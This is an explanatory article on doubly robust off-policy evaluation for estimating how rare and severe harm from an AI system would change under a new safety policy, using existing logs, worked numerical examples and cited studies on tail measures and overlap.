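# Doubly robust off-policy evaluation of the harm distribution: estimating rare and severe harm under a new deployment policy from existing logs

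## Background: predicting the harm of a policy that has not been run

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a decision rule would perform, using records from a period when a different rule was in force. Statisticians built its main tools for surveys and medical studies, and machine-learning researchers later applied them to advertising and web search. The developer of an AI system faces the same task when it wants to know how much harm a change in safety policy would cause before making it, for instance letting the system answer requests that it used to refuse. Doubly robust estimators, one family of these tools, combine a statistical model of harm with a reweighting of the old records. Since 2021, researchers have extended them from the average outcome to the whole distribution of outcomes, including rare and severe ones.

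The direct way to learn what a new policy does is to run it, but running a safety policy exposes users and third parties to the harm being studied. More generally, Jiang and Li (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that running a policy may be "expensive, risky, or unethical/illegal". Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, compares the problem to that of a doctor who wants to assess a new treatment when a randomised trial would be costly, slow or ethically problematic.

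The alternative is to use the old logs, but each record shows only what followed from the action the system took. If the system refused a request, the log doesn't show what the user would have done with a full answer. The logs lack this kind of outcome wherever the new policy would act differently from the old one. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) treat this as the central difficulty of off-policy evaluation in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*.

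### Potential outcomes and the assumptions that connect them to logs

A deployment policy is the rule, possibly random, that a deployed system uses to choose an action for each request. The policy includes filters, refusal rules, routing between models and the model itself. The context, x, is the information available for that choice, such as the text of the request and the history of the account. The action, a, is what the system chooses to do. The harm score, Y, measures the severity of the harm from that one interaction, and higher is worse. The logging policy, β, is the policy that produced the logs, and β(a | x) is its probability of taking action a in context x. The target policy, π, is the new policy whose harm the developer wants to predict.

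For every request and every possible action there is a potential outcome, Y(a): the harm score that would follow if the system took action a on that request. A request that the system may either answer or refuse has two potential outcomes, and the log holds one of them. The mean harm of the target policy is an average over both kinds, seen and unseen:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid x]\Big].$$

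Logs can answer a question about unseen outcomes only under assumptions. The standard ones are these:

- Consistency: the recorded harm score is the potential outcome of the recorded action.
- No unrecorded cause drives both the action and the harm, so that among requests with the same context the choice of action is unrelated to the potential outcomes.
- Overlap: the logging policy had a positive chance of taking every action that the target policy may take, in every context.

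In Taufiq's medical example, the second assumption is that the data contain everything clinicians used to choose a treatment. A refusal rule that depends only on the logged text and a random draw satisfies this by construction. The assumption is less safe when people make the choice. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a language model known for it, and then rates the summary more favorably than another reader would. On overlap, Agarwal and Kakade (2019) point out in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* that if the two policies systematically disagree on some share of contexts, an error of about that size is in general unavoidable.

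With the assumptions in place the unseen outcomes drop out of the problem. Write q(x, a) for the expected harm score in the logs given context and action. Consistency and the absence of unrecorded causes make q(x, a) equal to the expected potential outcome E[Y(a) | x]. Overlap then allows the analyst to form the importance weight w = π(a | x)/β(a | x), the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by the logging policy's probability of it, without ever dividing by zero. Averaging the weighted harm over the logging policy's own choices gives

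$$\mathbb{E}[wY\mid x] = \sum_a \beta(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\beta(a\mid x)}\,q(x,a) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a),$$

which is the target policy's mean harm in that context.

Off-policy evaluation estimates what would have happened if the new policy had been running during the logging period. Agarwal and Kakade note that this estimate is also a forecast only if the mix of contexts stays the same. That condition may not hold for a safety policy, because users who discover that the system now answers a certain kind of request may send more of them.

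### A worked example

In an invented example, 90% of a system's requests are ordinary and 10% are borderline. The system can answer fully or cautiously. On ordinary requests, the old and new policies both answer fully with probability 0.9. On borderline requests, the old policy answers fully with probability 0.2 and the new one with probability 0.6. The harm score is 0, 1, 10 or 100, with the probabilities below.

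| Request and action | Old policy | New policy | Weight | Score at least 1 | Score at least 10 | Score 100 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0059 |
| Ordinary, cautious | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0059 |
| Borderline, full | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.32 |
| Borderline, cautious | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.077 |

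The last column is calculated from the three before it. A full answer to a borderline request scores exactly 1 with probability 0.03, exactly 10 with probability 0.019 and 100 with probability 0.001, so its mean score is 1 × 0.03 + 10 × 0.019 + 100 × 0.001 = 0.32.

Averaged over requests and actions, the old policy causes 17.9 points of harm per thousand requests and the new one would cause 27.6, an increase of just over half. The developer has only the logs, in which borderline requests make up nearly half of the cautious answers but only about 2% of the full ones. Borderline requests cause far more harm on average whichever way the system answers, so logged cautious answers average 39.4 points per thousand and logged full answers 13.5. Comparing these two averages directly would wrongly suggest that answering cautiously increases harm.

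### Three estimators of mean harm

The direct method fits an outcome model, written q̂(x, a), which predicts the harm score from context and action. The analyst then goes through the n logged contexts and averages the predictions over the actions that the target policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DM}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a).$$

The estimate uses no weights, so its variance is low, but it is only as accurate as the model. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues observe that the model is fitted without regard to the target policy, so it may be most accurate for actions that the target policy seldom takes. In the worked example, the borderline full answers matter most but make up 2% of the log.

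Inverse propensity weighting dispenses with the outcome model and uses the recorded harm scores themselves:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPW}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,Y_i.$$

The new policy gives full answers to borderline requests three times as often as the old one did, so each record of such an answer gets a weight of 3, and each record of a cautious answer to a borderline request gets a weight of 1/2. If the logging probabilities are right, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many hypothetical logs is the true value. However, weighting increases the variance of the estimate, because large weights multiply any noise in the harm scores.

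The doubly robust estimator begins with the direct method's prediction and adds the weighted errors that the outcome model made on the logs:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a) + w_i\big(Y_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The estimator is consistent (it approaches the true value as the log grows) when either the outcome model or the action probabilities are right. If the outcome model is right, its errors average to zero, so wrong weights do not bias the estimate. If the weights are right, the second term measures the model's bias under the target policy and removes it. The outcome model should also not be fitted to the same records used in the correction. Agarwal and Kakade describe the usual remedy, cross-fitting, which splits the log in two, fits a model on each half, applies each model to the other half and averages the results.

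Two mistakes in the worked example show the property at work. Suppose first that the outcome model leaves out the action and predicts the same harm, 0.1256, for every borderline request, which is the logged average. Suppose next that the developer believes the old policy answered borderline requests fully with probability 0.4, when the truth is 0.2. With an unlimited log the three estimators would settle at these values, in points of harm per thousand requests:

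| Mistake | Direct method | Inverse propensity weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 27.6 | 27.6 |
| Outcome model leaves out the action | 17.9 | 27.6 | 27.6 |
| Wrong logging probability | 27.6 | 19.0 | 27.6 |
| Both | 17.9 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

With the faulty outcome model, the direct method estimates harm at 17.9, which is no change. The doubly robust estimate starts from the same 17.9, and its correction term adds the missing 9.7.

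The correction does much less to reduce noise here. A log of 100,000 requests should contain about two borderline full answers with a score of 100. Each enters the weighted sum as 300 and moves the estimate by 3 points per thousand. Even a perfect outcome model predicts 0.32 for such a request, so the error to be weighted is 99.68 and the jump is practically the same. This follows from Agarwal and Kakade's variance formulas, in which the part of the variance that comes from chance in the outcome, given context and action, carries the squared weight in both estimators. With the numbers above, a perfect outcome model lowers the variance of the weighted estimate by less than 1%. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) gives the general large-sample result that the doubly robust estimator is at least as efficient as plain weighting when both models are correct,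 but for rare harm the gain can be very small.

Double robustness is therefore more useful to a developer when β must be estimated than when it is known. If a randomised rule made the choice and the system stored the probability, the weights are exact and plain weighting is already unbiased. If a language model itself decided whether to refuse, the analyst must usually estimate the probability, and double robustness can protect against errors in that estimate.

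### Where double robustness comes from

Doubly robust estimation grew out of the study of missing data. Off-policy evaluation is closely related, because the potential outcome of an action that the system did not take is a missing value. In *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed*, Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994) proposed a class of inverse-probability-weighted estimators for regressions in which some explanatory variables are missing for some subjects. They showed that the best estimator in the class attains the lowest variance theoretically possible in large samples. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), a survey of Robins's work, Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins recognised the double robustness of these estimators only in 1999, and an estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman had proposed for sample surveys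 in 1976 turned out to have the same property.

Bang and Robins (2005), in *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models*, made the method easy to use by recasting it as an ordinary regression with one extra variable, the inverse of the estimated probability. They argued that it gives the analyst "two chances, instead of only one" to draw a valid inference. In their simulations, with samples of 500 and a true mean of 1, the average error was 0.02 or less in size when only one of the two models was wrong. When both were wrong, it was −0.32, compared with −0.31 for weighting alone with its wrong model and −0.36 for regression alone with its wrong model. Kang and Schafer (2007) also concluded, from a different simulation, that two wrong models are no better than one in at least some settings. The worked example was therefore somewhat lucky, since the doubly robust estimate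 was still the closest to the truth when both models were wrong.

In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) applied the doubly robust estimator to policy evaluation without assuming that either model is exactly right. For a target policy that always picks one action per context, let Δ be the outcome model's error for that action, and let δ be one minus the ratio of the true to the estimated logging probability. The bias of the doubly robust estimator is then the average of the product Δδ over contexts, whereas the direct method's bias is the average of Δ alone. The product is smaller than either error when both are small, but not necessarily when both are large.

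They also tested the estimators on nine public classification datasets, revealing the outcome of only one randomly chosen label for each example. Weighting and the doubly robust estimator were unbiased, while the direct method with a linear model was biased. The doubly robust estimates also varied less than the weighted ones. This gain in precision does not carry over to harm scores of 100, because classification errors are far more common than severe harms and a model can predict a fair share of those errors. Jiang and Li then extended the doubly robust estimator from single decisions to sequences of decisions. A main motive was to check a new policy before deployment.

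Researchers have begun to apply off-policy evaluation to deployed language models. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) used logs of 280 rated turns from seven users of a health coach to estimate what would happen if the coach always used its software tools, never used them, or followed various rules for when to use them. They had to reconstruct the logging probabilities with fitted classifiers. They used a doubly robust estimator for user satisfaction and a weighted estimator for tool success. Always using a tool had the highest combined average, at 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524). But for users with low health literacy and high self-confidence, it did worse than never using a tool on both tool success and satisfaction. The combined average does not show this difference, though seven users spread over four groups are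 too few to establish that such people would really fare worse.

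## Choosing which part of the harm distribution to estimate

In the worked example, a developer who estimated only the harm rate, however precisely, would miss an increase in severe harm under the new policy. The harm rate, the share of requests with a score of at least 1, is 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0095, or 0.95%, under both policies, because full and cautious answers to a borderline request are equally likely to do some harm. But full answers are ten times as likely as cautious ones to score 100, and the new policy gives them more often. The probability of that score is therefore 0.1 × (0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 0.0001) = 0.000028 under the old policy and 0.1 × (0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.0001) = 0.000064 under the new one.

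The same calculation for a score of at least 10 gives 0.00065 and 0.00137. The mean scores, calculated earlier, are 0.0179 and 0.0276 points per request.

| Quantity | Old policy | New policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, per 100,000 requests | 950 | 950 | 1.0 |
| Score at least 10, per 100,000 | 65 | 137 | 2.1 |
| Score 100, per 100,000 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| Mean score | 0.0179 | 0.0276 | 1.5 |
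| 99% quantile | 0 | 0 | – |
| 99.9% quantile | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 99.99% quantile | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 1.79 | 2.76 | 1.5 |
| Average of the worst 0.1% | 9.4 | 15.8 | 1.7 |
| Average of the worst 0.01% | 35.2 | 67.6 | 1.9 |

### Exceedance probabilities, quantiles and tail averages

Write Y_π for the harm score of a randomly chosen request under policy π. The exceedance probability at level y is the chance that the score reaches or passes y:

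$$S_\pi(y)=\Pr(Y_\pi\ge y)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\Pr(Y(a)\ge y\mid x)\Big].$$

One option is to estimate the probability that harm reaches or exceeds a chosen level. This probability is the mean of a yes-or-no variable, so the estimators for mean harm apply to it directly. It does not distinguish a score just over the level from one far beyond it. The developer should fix the level before seeing the results, to avoid picking whichever one looks best.

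A quantile starts from a share of requests and returns a score. The τ-quantile is the lowest score that at least a share τ of requests do not exceed:

$$Q_\pi(\tau)=\inf\{y:\Pr(Y_\pi\le y)\ge\tau\}.$$

A quantile does not depend on how the scores above it are distributed. The 99.99% quantile in the table is 10 under both policies, although the rate of scores of 100 more than doubles. A quantile can also jump when the distribution changes slightly. If the harm rate were 1.05% instead of 0.95%, the 99% quantile would be 1 instead of 0. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021) note in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* that bounding the error in the estimated distribution also bounds the error in the mean and the tail average, but not the error in a quantile.

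They also point out that quantiles are not "coherent", a term for risk measures that meet several consistency conditions. One condition, which quantiles can violate, is that the risk of a sum never exceeds the sum of the risks. Suppose each of two responses in a conversation has an independent 0.6% chance of harm. The 99% quantile of harm is zero for each response but above zero for the conversation, which has about a 1.2% chance of harm.

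The tail average, or conditional value-at-risk, is the mean score among the worst share α of requests. In *Treatment Effect Risk*, Kallus (2022) gives a definition for the lower tail, which becomes this for harm:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Y_\pi)=\min_t\Big\{t+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Y_\pi-t,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The minimum occurs at the (1 − α)-quantile. The formula matters because harm data contain many ties, mostly at zero. Under the old policy, the worst 1% of requests consists of the 0.95% that did harm and 0.05% that did none, which gives an average of 1.79. The simpler method of averaging all scores at or above the 99% quantile would fail here because that quantile is zero, so the result would be the mean of the whole distribution.

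For scores that are never negative, Huang and colleagues' general formula expresses both averages through the exceedance curve:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_\pi]=\int_0^\infty S_\pi(y)\,dy,\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Y_\pi)=\int_0^\infty\min\Big\{\frac{S_\pi(y)}{\alpha},1\Big\}\,dy.$$

An analyst who has estimated the whole curve can therefore read every quantity in the table from it.

### When severity levels are only ranks

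A mean or a tail average treats harm scores as amounts, so a score of 100 must represent ten times as much harm as a score of 10. That may be reasonable for money lost, but many severity scales only rank harms. For example, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude as none, mild, moderate or severe for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. This scale does not specify how many moderate cases are as bad as one severe case. *Treatment Effects on Ordinal Outcomes* (2015) concludes that averages of ranked outcomes have no well-defined meaning unless the distances between levels also have one.

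Mandel and Rodan (2026), in *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence*, show that a difference between two mean scores is a weighted sum of the differences in exceedance probability, where the weights are the gaps between adjacent scores. With scores of 0, 1, 10 and 100, the new policy in the worked example raises mean harm by 54%. Scoring the same four levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 makes the increase 7%, and giving the top level 1,000 makes it 98%. The exceedance probabilities are the same in all three cases.

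None of the new policy's exceedance probabilities is lower than the old policy's, so no scores that increase with severity could give it a lower mean harm. When some exceedance probabilities rise and others fall, the choice of scores can determine which policy has the lower mean. If the new policy also cut the harm rate to 0.85%, mean harm would fall by 2% on the 0-to-3 scale but rise by 49% on the original one. When a scale only ranks harms, it is therefore safer to report the exceedance probability at each level.

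Published evaluations of language models show the same dependence on scale. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) scored eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and compared the average of each model's worst 5% of scores. It describes the scores as "ordinally meaningful", but a tail average also depends on the distances between scores. On the paper's logarithmic scale, the tail average of Llama 3.1 405B is five times that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (8.40 against 1.69). On the original 0-to-1 scale, it is only 29% higher (0.998 against 0.772). The tail averages also add little to the ranking here, since ordering the models by mean instead swaps only one adjacent pair.

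Some researchers also estimate the tail index, which describes how quickly the probability of exceeding a level falls as the level rises. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested it on the toxicity of four models' responses to 30,000 prompts. When Zhou used the toxicity classifier's probabilities as scores, the estimates were between 0.9 and 1.2, which would indicate very heavy tails. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds and moved the threshold further into the tail, the estimates were close to zero or slightly negative, indicating light tails. Zhou found no evidence that the index distinguished models with similar means and tail averages.

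### Responses, conversations, users and days

Each of these quantities also needs a unit, such as a single response or a whole conversation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimated the share of responses in which OpenAI's models misbehave, labelling only the final turn of each conversation. They used yes-or-no categories, so the rates do not separate mild from severe cases within a category. Sharma and colleagues rated whole conversations, which suits harms that build up, such as a user gradually handing over moral judgments to the assistant. A conversation score needs a rule for combining harm across responses, such as taking the worst response or adding up the harm from all of them.

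No fixed factor converts rates between units such as messages and users. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% and 0.03%. The rate per user is seven times the rate per message for psychosis or mania and five times for attachment. For a given rate per message, the rate per user is higher when each person sends more messages and lower when the affected messages come from fewer people.

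Multiplying the probability per request by the number of requests gives an expected count. At one million requests a day, the new policy in the worked example would raise the expected number of scores of 100 from 28 to 64 a day. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, which they translate into about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations.

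For a harm so grave that one case is too many, the developer may prefer the chance of at least one. If request i produces the harm with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give this chance as

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

In the worked example, the probability of at least one severe harm over 10,000 requests is 24% under the old policy and 47% under the new one. Over a million requests, it is practically 100% under both, so it no longer distinguishes the policies, while the expected count still does. The expected count also does not require independence. If severe harms cluster, for instance because one user repeats a successful request, the same number of cases falls on fewer days.

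All of these figures depend on the mix of requests. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate exceedance probabilities for behaviors such as extremely long responses, using prompts from an artificial distribution. They warn against reading the results as rates in deployment. Logs have an advantage here because their requests come from real use. Risk can still vary greatly between those requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports queries for which a harmful output appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. A developer therefore cannot infer the risk of the deployment from the risk of a single request.

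### The harm distribution and the number of people made worse off

Two policies can have identical harm distributions and still harm different people. Kallus illustrates this with a treatment that leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged, as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The treatment affects nobody if each person's outcomes with and without it are equal, but if those two outcomes are unrelated, the worst-affected tenth of people lose about 2.5 points on average. Data on the two distributions can't distinguish these cases.

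To count the people made worse off, an analyst would have to know both potential outcomes of the same person. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that even unlimited data cannot determine this share, except in special cases such as an outcome that the context fully predicts. The data do set limits. Let p_old(x) and p_new(x) be the probabilities of harm in context x under the old and new treatment. Rewritten for harm, Kallus's bounds on the share of people harmed only under the new treatment are

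$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}},\,0)\big]\ \le\ \text{share newly harmed}\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[\min(p_{\text{new}},\,1-p_{\text{old}})\big].$$

No narrower interval is possible without further assumptions. If an analyst knew only that the harm rate is 0.95% under both policies, the share newly harmed could be anything from 0 to 0.95%. Context narrows the range. Suppose each request comes from a different person, and the new policy answers fully wherever the old one would have, plus another 40% of borderline requests. Then only 4% of all requests receive a different action, and the bounds are as follows:

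| Harm level | Net change per 100,000 | Newly reaching this level, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0 | 0 to 200 |
| At least 10 | 72 | 72 to 80 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.6 to 4.0 |

When harm is rare, the width of the interval is the average of the smaller of the two probabilities. The interval is therefore narrow for a severe harm that the old action seldom caused, and the net change in that harm's exceedance probability is close to the share of people newly exposed to it. By contrast, a net change of zero in the harm rate could mean that up to 200 people are newly harmed and 200 others are spared.

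Wider intervals are common elsewhere. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) bounds the share of borrowers who would face higher costs if required to follow a structured repayment plan only between a few percent and 72%. Assuming that each borrower keeps the same rank in the cost distribution gives a single estimate, that about 90% would benefit, but the data cannot confirm that assumption. Mandel and Rodan examine the milder assumption that people who do well under one treatment also tend to do well under the other. They show by counterexample that common versions of this assumption do not justify the narrower bounds others have proposed.

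The right question depends on the decision. Kallus cites Imbens and Wooldridge's view that a policymaker should choose between the two overall distributions, but objects that this neglects the individuals who end up worse off. A developer who wants to limit total severe harm needs only the distributions. If the developer is also worried that harm may shift from some people to others, they should report the bounds as well and compare the distributions within groups that can be identified in the logs.

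### When the mean is enough

Estimating mean harm doesn't require choosing a threshold or tail share, and the logs usually give a more precise estimate of it than of the probability of a rare extreme. In the worked example, with 100,000 logged requests, the standard error of the weighted estimate would be about 17% of the true value for the new policy's mean harm and 67% for its probability of a score of 100.

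In one common situation a tail average adds nothing to the mean. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, state the result for rewards: if the share of outcomes below the best possible one is smaller than α, the average of the worst α is a linear function of the mean. For harm scores whose best value is zero, it becomes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Y_\pi)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y_\pi]}{\alpha}\qquad\text{if }\Pr(Y_\pi>0)<\alpha.$$

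When α is at least as large as the harm rate, the worst α of requests includes every harmful request, and harmless ones fill the remainder. If a system does harm in 1% of interactions, for example, a developer who reports the average of the worst 5% is reporting the mean multiplied by 20. In the worked example, the harm rate of 0.95% is below 1%, so the average of the worst 1% is 100 times the mean under both policies. The worst 0.1% excludes most of the mild harms, and its average rises by 68% while the mean rises by 54%.

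Bourigault and colleagues tested what this implies for evaluation budgets. They had language models answer questions and then review their own answers, and compared rules for choosing which steps to sample when estimating the average of the worst 10% of runs. On financial questions, where error rates were mostly below 10%, a rule designed for the tail was clearly worse than one designed for the mean in 15 of 16 settings and clearly better in none. On general-knowledge questions with heavy penalties for confident mistakes, failures were more frequent and the tail rule was clearly better in 23 of 24 settings.

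The condition requires harmless interactions to score exactly zero. A classifier that gives every response a small positive toxicity score does not meet it, even if almost all responses are harmless.

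## Checking that the logs cover the new policy

Whichever part of the harm distribution the developer chooses to estimate, the logs are sufficient only where overlap holds, meaning that the old policy had a positive chance of taking any action the new one may take. If that chance was small, the estimate is noisy, but more data will reduce the noise. If it was zero for some action, the logs lack part of the information needed for the estimate, and collecting more of them under the old policy will not add it.

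Safety policies often lack overlap because many of them are fixed thresholds. Google's *Safety settings*, a documentation page for Gemini developers, describes a filter with several levels. "Block some" stops content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe, while "Block few" stops only content with a high probability. If a developer switches from "Block some" to "Block few", users can receive medium-probability responses, but the old logs contain no case of a user receiving one. This is true even if the model chooses its words at random, because the old setting blocks every such response.

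The logs may lack the responses that could cause severe harm. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the filter for cloud customers rates both how likely a response is to be harmful and how severe the harm might be, and by default it blocks on either rating. Google notes that content can have a low probability of harm but a high severity. If a customer who blocks only "high" ratings switches to using the probability rating alone, the newly released responses are those rated "high" for severity but not for probability.

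Tightening a filter also violates overlap, because the old policy never refused the additional requests that the new one will refuse. This violation is often less serious, because the developer may have good reason to assume that a refusal causes almost no harm. That assumption is harder to justify for some requests, such as one from a person in a medical emergency.

### Two worlds with the same logs

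*StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026), a paper mainly about selecting language models with statistical guarantees, uses a two-action example to prove that logs without overlap cannot support a guarantee. The old policy always takes one action and receives a reward of 0. The new policy always takes the other action, which gives a reward of −1 in one world and +1 in the other. Because the old policy never tries that action, the two worlds produce identical logs, even though every quantile of the new policy's reward is −1 in the first world and +1 in the second.

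A procedure that uses only the logs must give the same output in both worlds. If it gives a lower bound on reward that holds in both, that bound can be no higher than −1, which the analyst knew before looking at any data. If rewards have no known lower limit, the procedure cannot give a finite lower bound that holds in both worlds.

Suppose the old policy refuses every request of a certain kind, which scores 0 for harm, and the new policy answers them all. The logs contain no answers to these requests, so they are consistent with every answer scoring 0 and with every answer scoring 100. The only upper limit that holds in both cases is 100, the top of the scale.

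Double robustness does not help here because every record is a refusal, which the new policy never chooses. Every importance weight is therefore zero, and the correction term vanishes. The estimate is then only the outcome model's prediction for an action that never appears in its data. If the model predicts the same score for every request, the usual formula even gives a standard error of zero.

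### When a small share is uncovered

Most changes of policy affect only some requests. Let u be the share of the new policy's interactions in which it takes an action that the old policy never took in that context:

$$u=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a:\,\beta(a\mid x)=0}\pi(a\mid x)\Big].$$

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) calls this share the "support divergence" and shows that plain weighting omits exactly the expected outcome of the uncovered actions. Harm scores are never negative, so this omission can only make the new policy look safer than it is. Collecting more data does not reduce the omission.

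The same reasoning gives limits for each exceedance probability. Let S_cov(y) be the probability that the new policy takes a covered action and the score reaches y. The uncovered interactions add at least nothing and at most u:

$$S_{\text{cov}}(y)\ \le\ S_\pi(y)\ \le\ S_{\text{cov}}(y)+u.$$

The logs are compatible with every value in this range. The upper limit is never below u, so even an unlimited log cannot show that a harm is rarer than u. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) make the same split for mean outcomes in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* and trace such bounds to the economist Charles Manski.

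In the worked example, the old policy answers 20% of borderline requests fully. Suppose now that this is only an average, and that a filter kept 1% of borderline requests from ever getting a full answer. The new policy answers 60% of these fully, so u = 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.0006. That is about nine times the new policy's probability of a score of 100, which is 0.000064. If the filtered requests are in truth no more dangerous than other borderline ones, an unlimited log gives these limits:

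| Quantity | Old policy | New policy (true value) | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at least 1, per 100,000 | 950 | 950 | 947 | 1,007 |
| Score at least 10, per 100,000 | 65 | 137 | 136 | 196 |
| Score 100, per 100,000 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 66.3 |
| Mean score, per 1,000 requests | 17.9 | 27.6 | 27.4 | 87.4 |
| Average of the worst 0.1% | 9.4 | 15.8 | 15.7 | 69.7 |
| Average of the worst 0.01% | 35.2 | 67.6 | 67.1 | 100 |

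The gap hardly matters for the harm rate, but for the worst harm it leaves a range from a doubling to a 24-fold increase. A developer who would reject the new policy for doubling severe harm can do so based on the lower limit, but the logs are not enough to justify approving it.

The upper limits on the mean and the tail averages also depend on the scale's maximum. The average of the worst 0.01% has an upper limit of 100 because u is larger than 0.01%, so uncovered interactions could fill that whole tail. If the scale had no maximum, the mean and the tail averages would have no upper limit, but the exceedance probabilities would still be known to within u.

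### Checks on the logs

The analyst should first check whether the system recorded its action probabilities. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) reweights the whole outcome distribution, which requires the old policy's probability of each action it took. If the analyst has to estimate these probabilities, the error bounds are no longer guaranteed. If the old policy also used information that the log lacks, the estimate may not approach the true value as the log grows.

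The log should include the old policy's probability for every action, including those the system did not take, so that evaluators can check overlap. A fitted model of the old policy is a poor substitute because it rarely outputs exactly zero. It may assign a probability of 0.01 to an action that the old policy never took, which makes missing overlap look like weak overlap.

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) tests how much error comes from estimating the logging probabilities, using a benchmark of rules that treat the highest-scoring share of a population. Plain weighting was biased by more than 10% in 6.3% of settings with the true probabilities, and in 37% to 63% of settings with estimated ones, depending on the model. The typical error of the doubly robust estimator hardly changed. Li describes the benchmark's logging rules as hard to estimate,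 so estimation should add less error when the logging rule is simpler.

The next check is the largest weight, because a single record with weight w adds w/n to an estimated exceedance probability. In a log of 100,000 requests, one severe case with a weight of 50 would add 0.0005, nearly eight times the new policy's true probability of a score of 100. The largest weight in the worked example is only about 3. The analyst should compute this maximum over every action that the new policy might take in the logged contexts, because an action with a tiny logging probability has a huge weight but may not occur in the log.

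The effective sample size summarises all the weights:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

It equals the number of records when all weights are equal and falls as they become more uneven. For rare harm, the analyst should also compute it among the severe cases alone. In the original worked example, without the filter, a log of 100,000 requests gives roughly these figures:

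| Records | Expected number | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 90,900 |
| Score at least 1 | 950 | 620 |
| Score at least 10 | 65 | 50 |
| Score 100 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

For a rare outcome, the relative standard error of the weighted estimate is about one divided by the square root of the value in the last column. For a score of 100 that gives 67%, as found earlier. An analyst who looked only at the first row would wrongly conclude that reweighting had barely reduced precision.

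Li's benchmark shows how far to trust the overall effective sample size, at least for mean outcomes. Across 540 combinations of dataset, logging rule and target rule, the weighted estimate tended to have a large error when the effective sample size was low. In about 85% of comparisons between a setting with a bias above 10% and one without, the biased setting had the lower effective sample size. But the cut-off for a worrying value did not carry over from one dataset to another. The measure was also weak at distinguishing between candidate policies evaluated on the same log, and pointed in the right direction in only 58% of 450 logs.

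The effective sample size can even mislead when the treatment probabilities are estimated. In one test, Li replaced them with a single overall treatment rate, and the effective sample size was high although the error was large. The constant rate had removed the variation in the weights that the measure is meant to detect.

In the benchmark, overlap also depended more on whether the logging and target rules used the same scores than on how random the logging rule was. When they used the same scores, making the logging rule more or less random changed the median effective sample size by only about four percentage points. The median fell from 56% to 19% of the log when the logging rule used scores unrelated to the target rule's. A developer should therefore check how often the old policy took the actions that the new one prefers, because even a highly random policy may take them only rarely.

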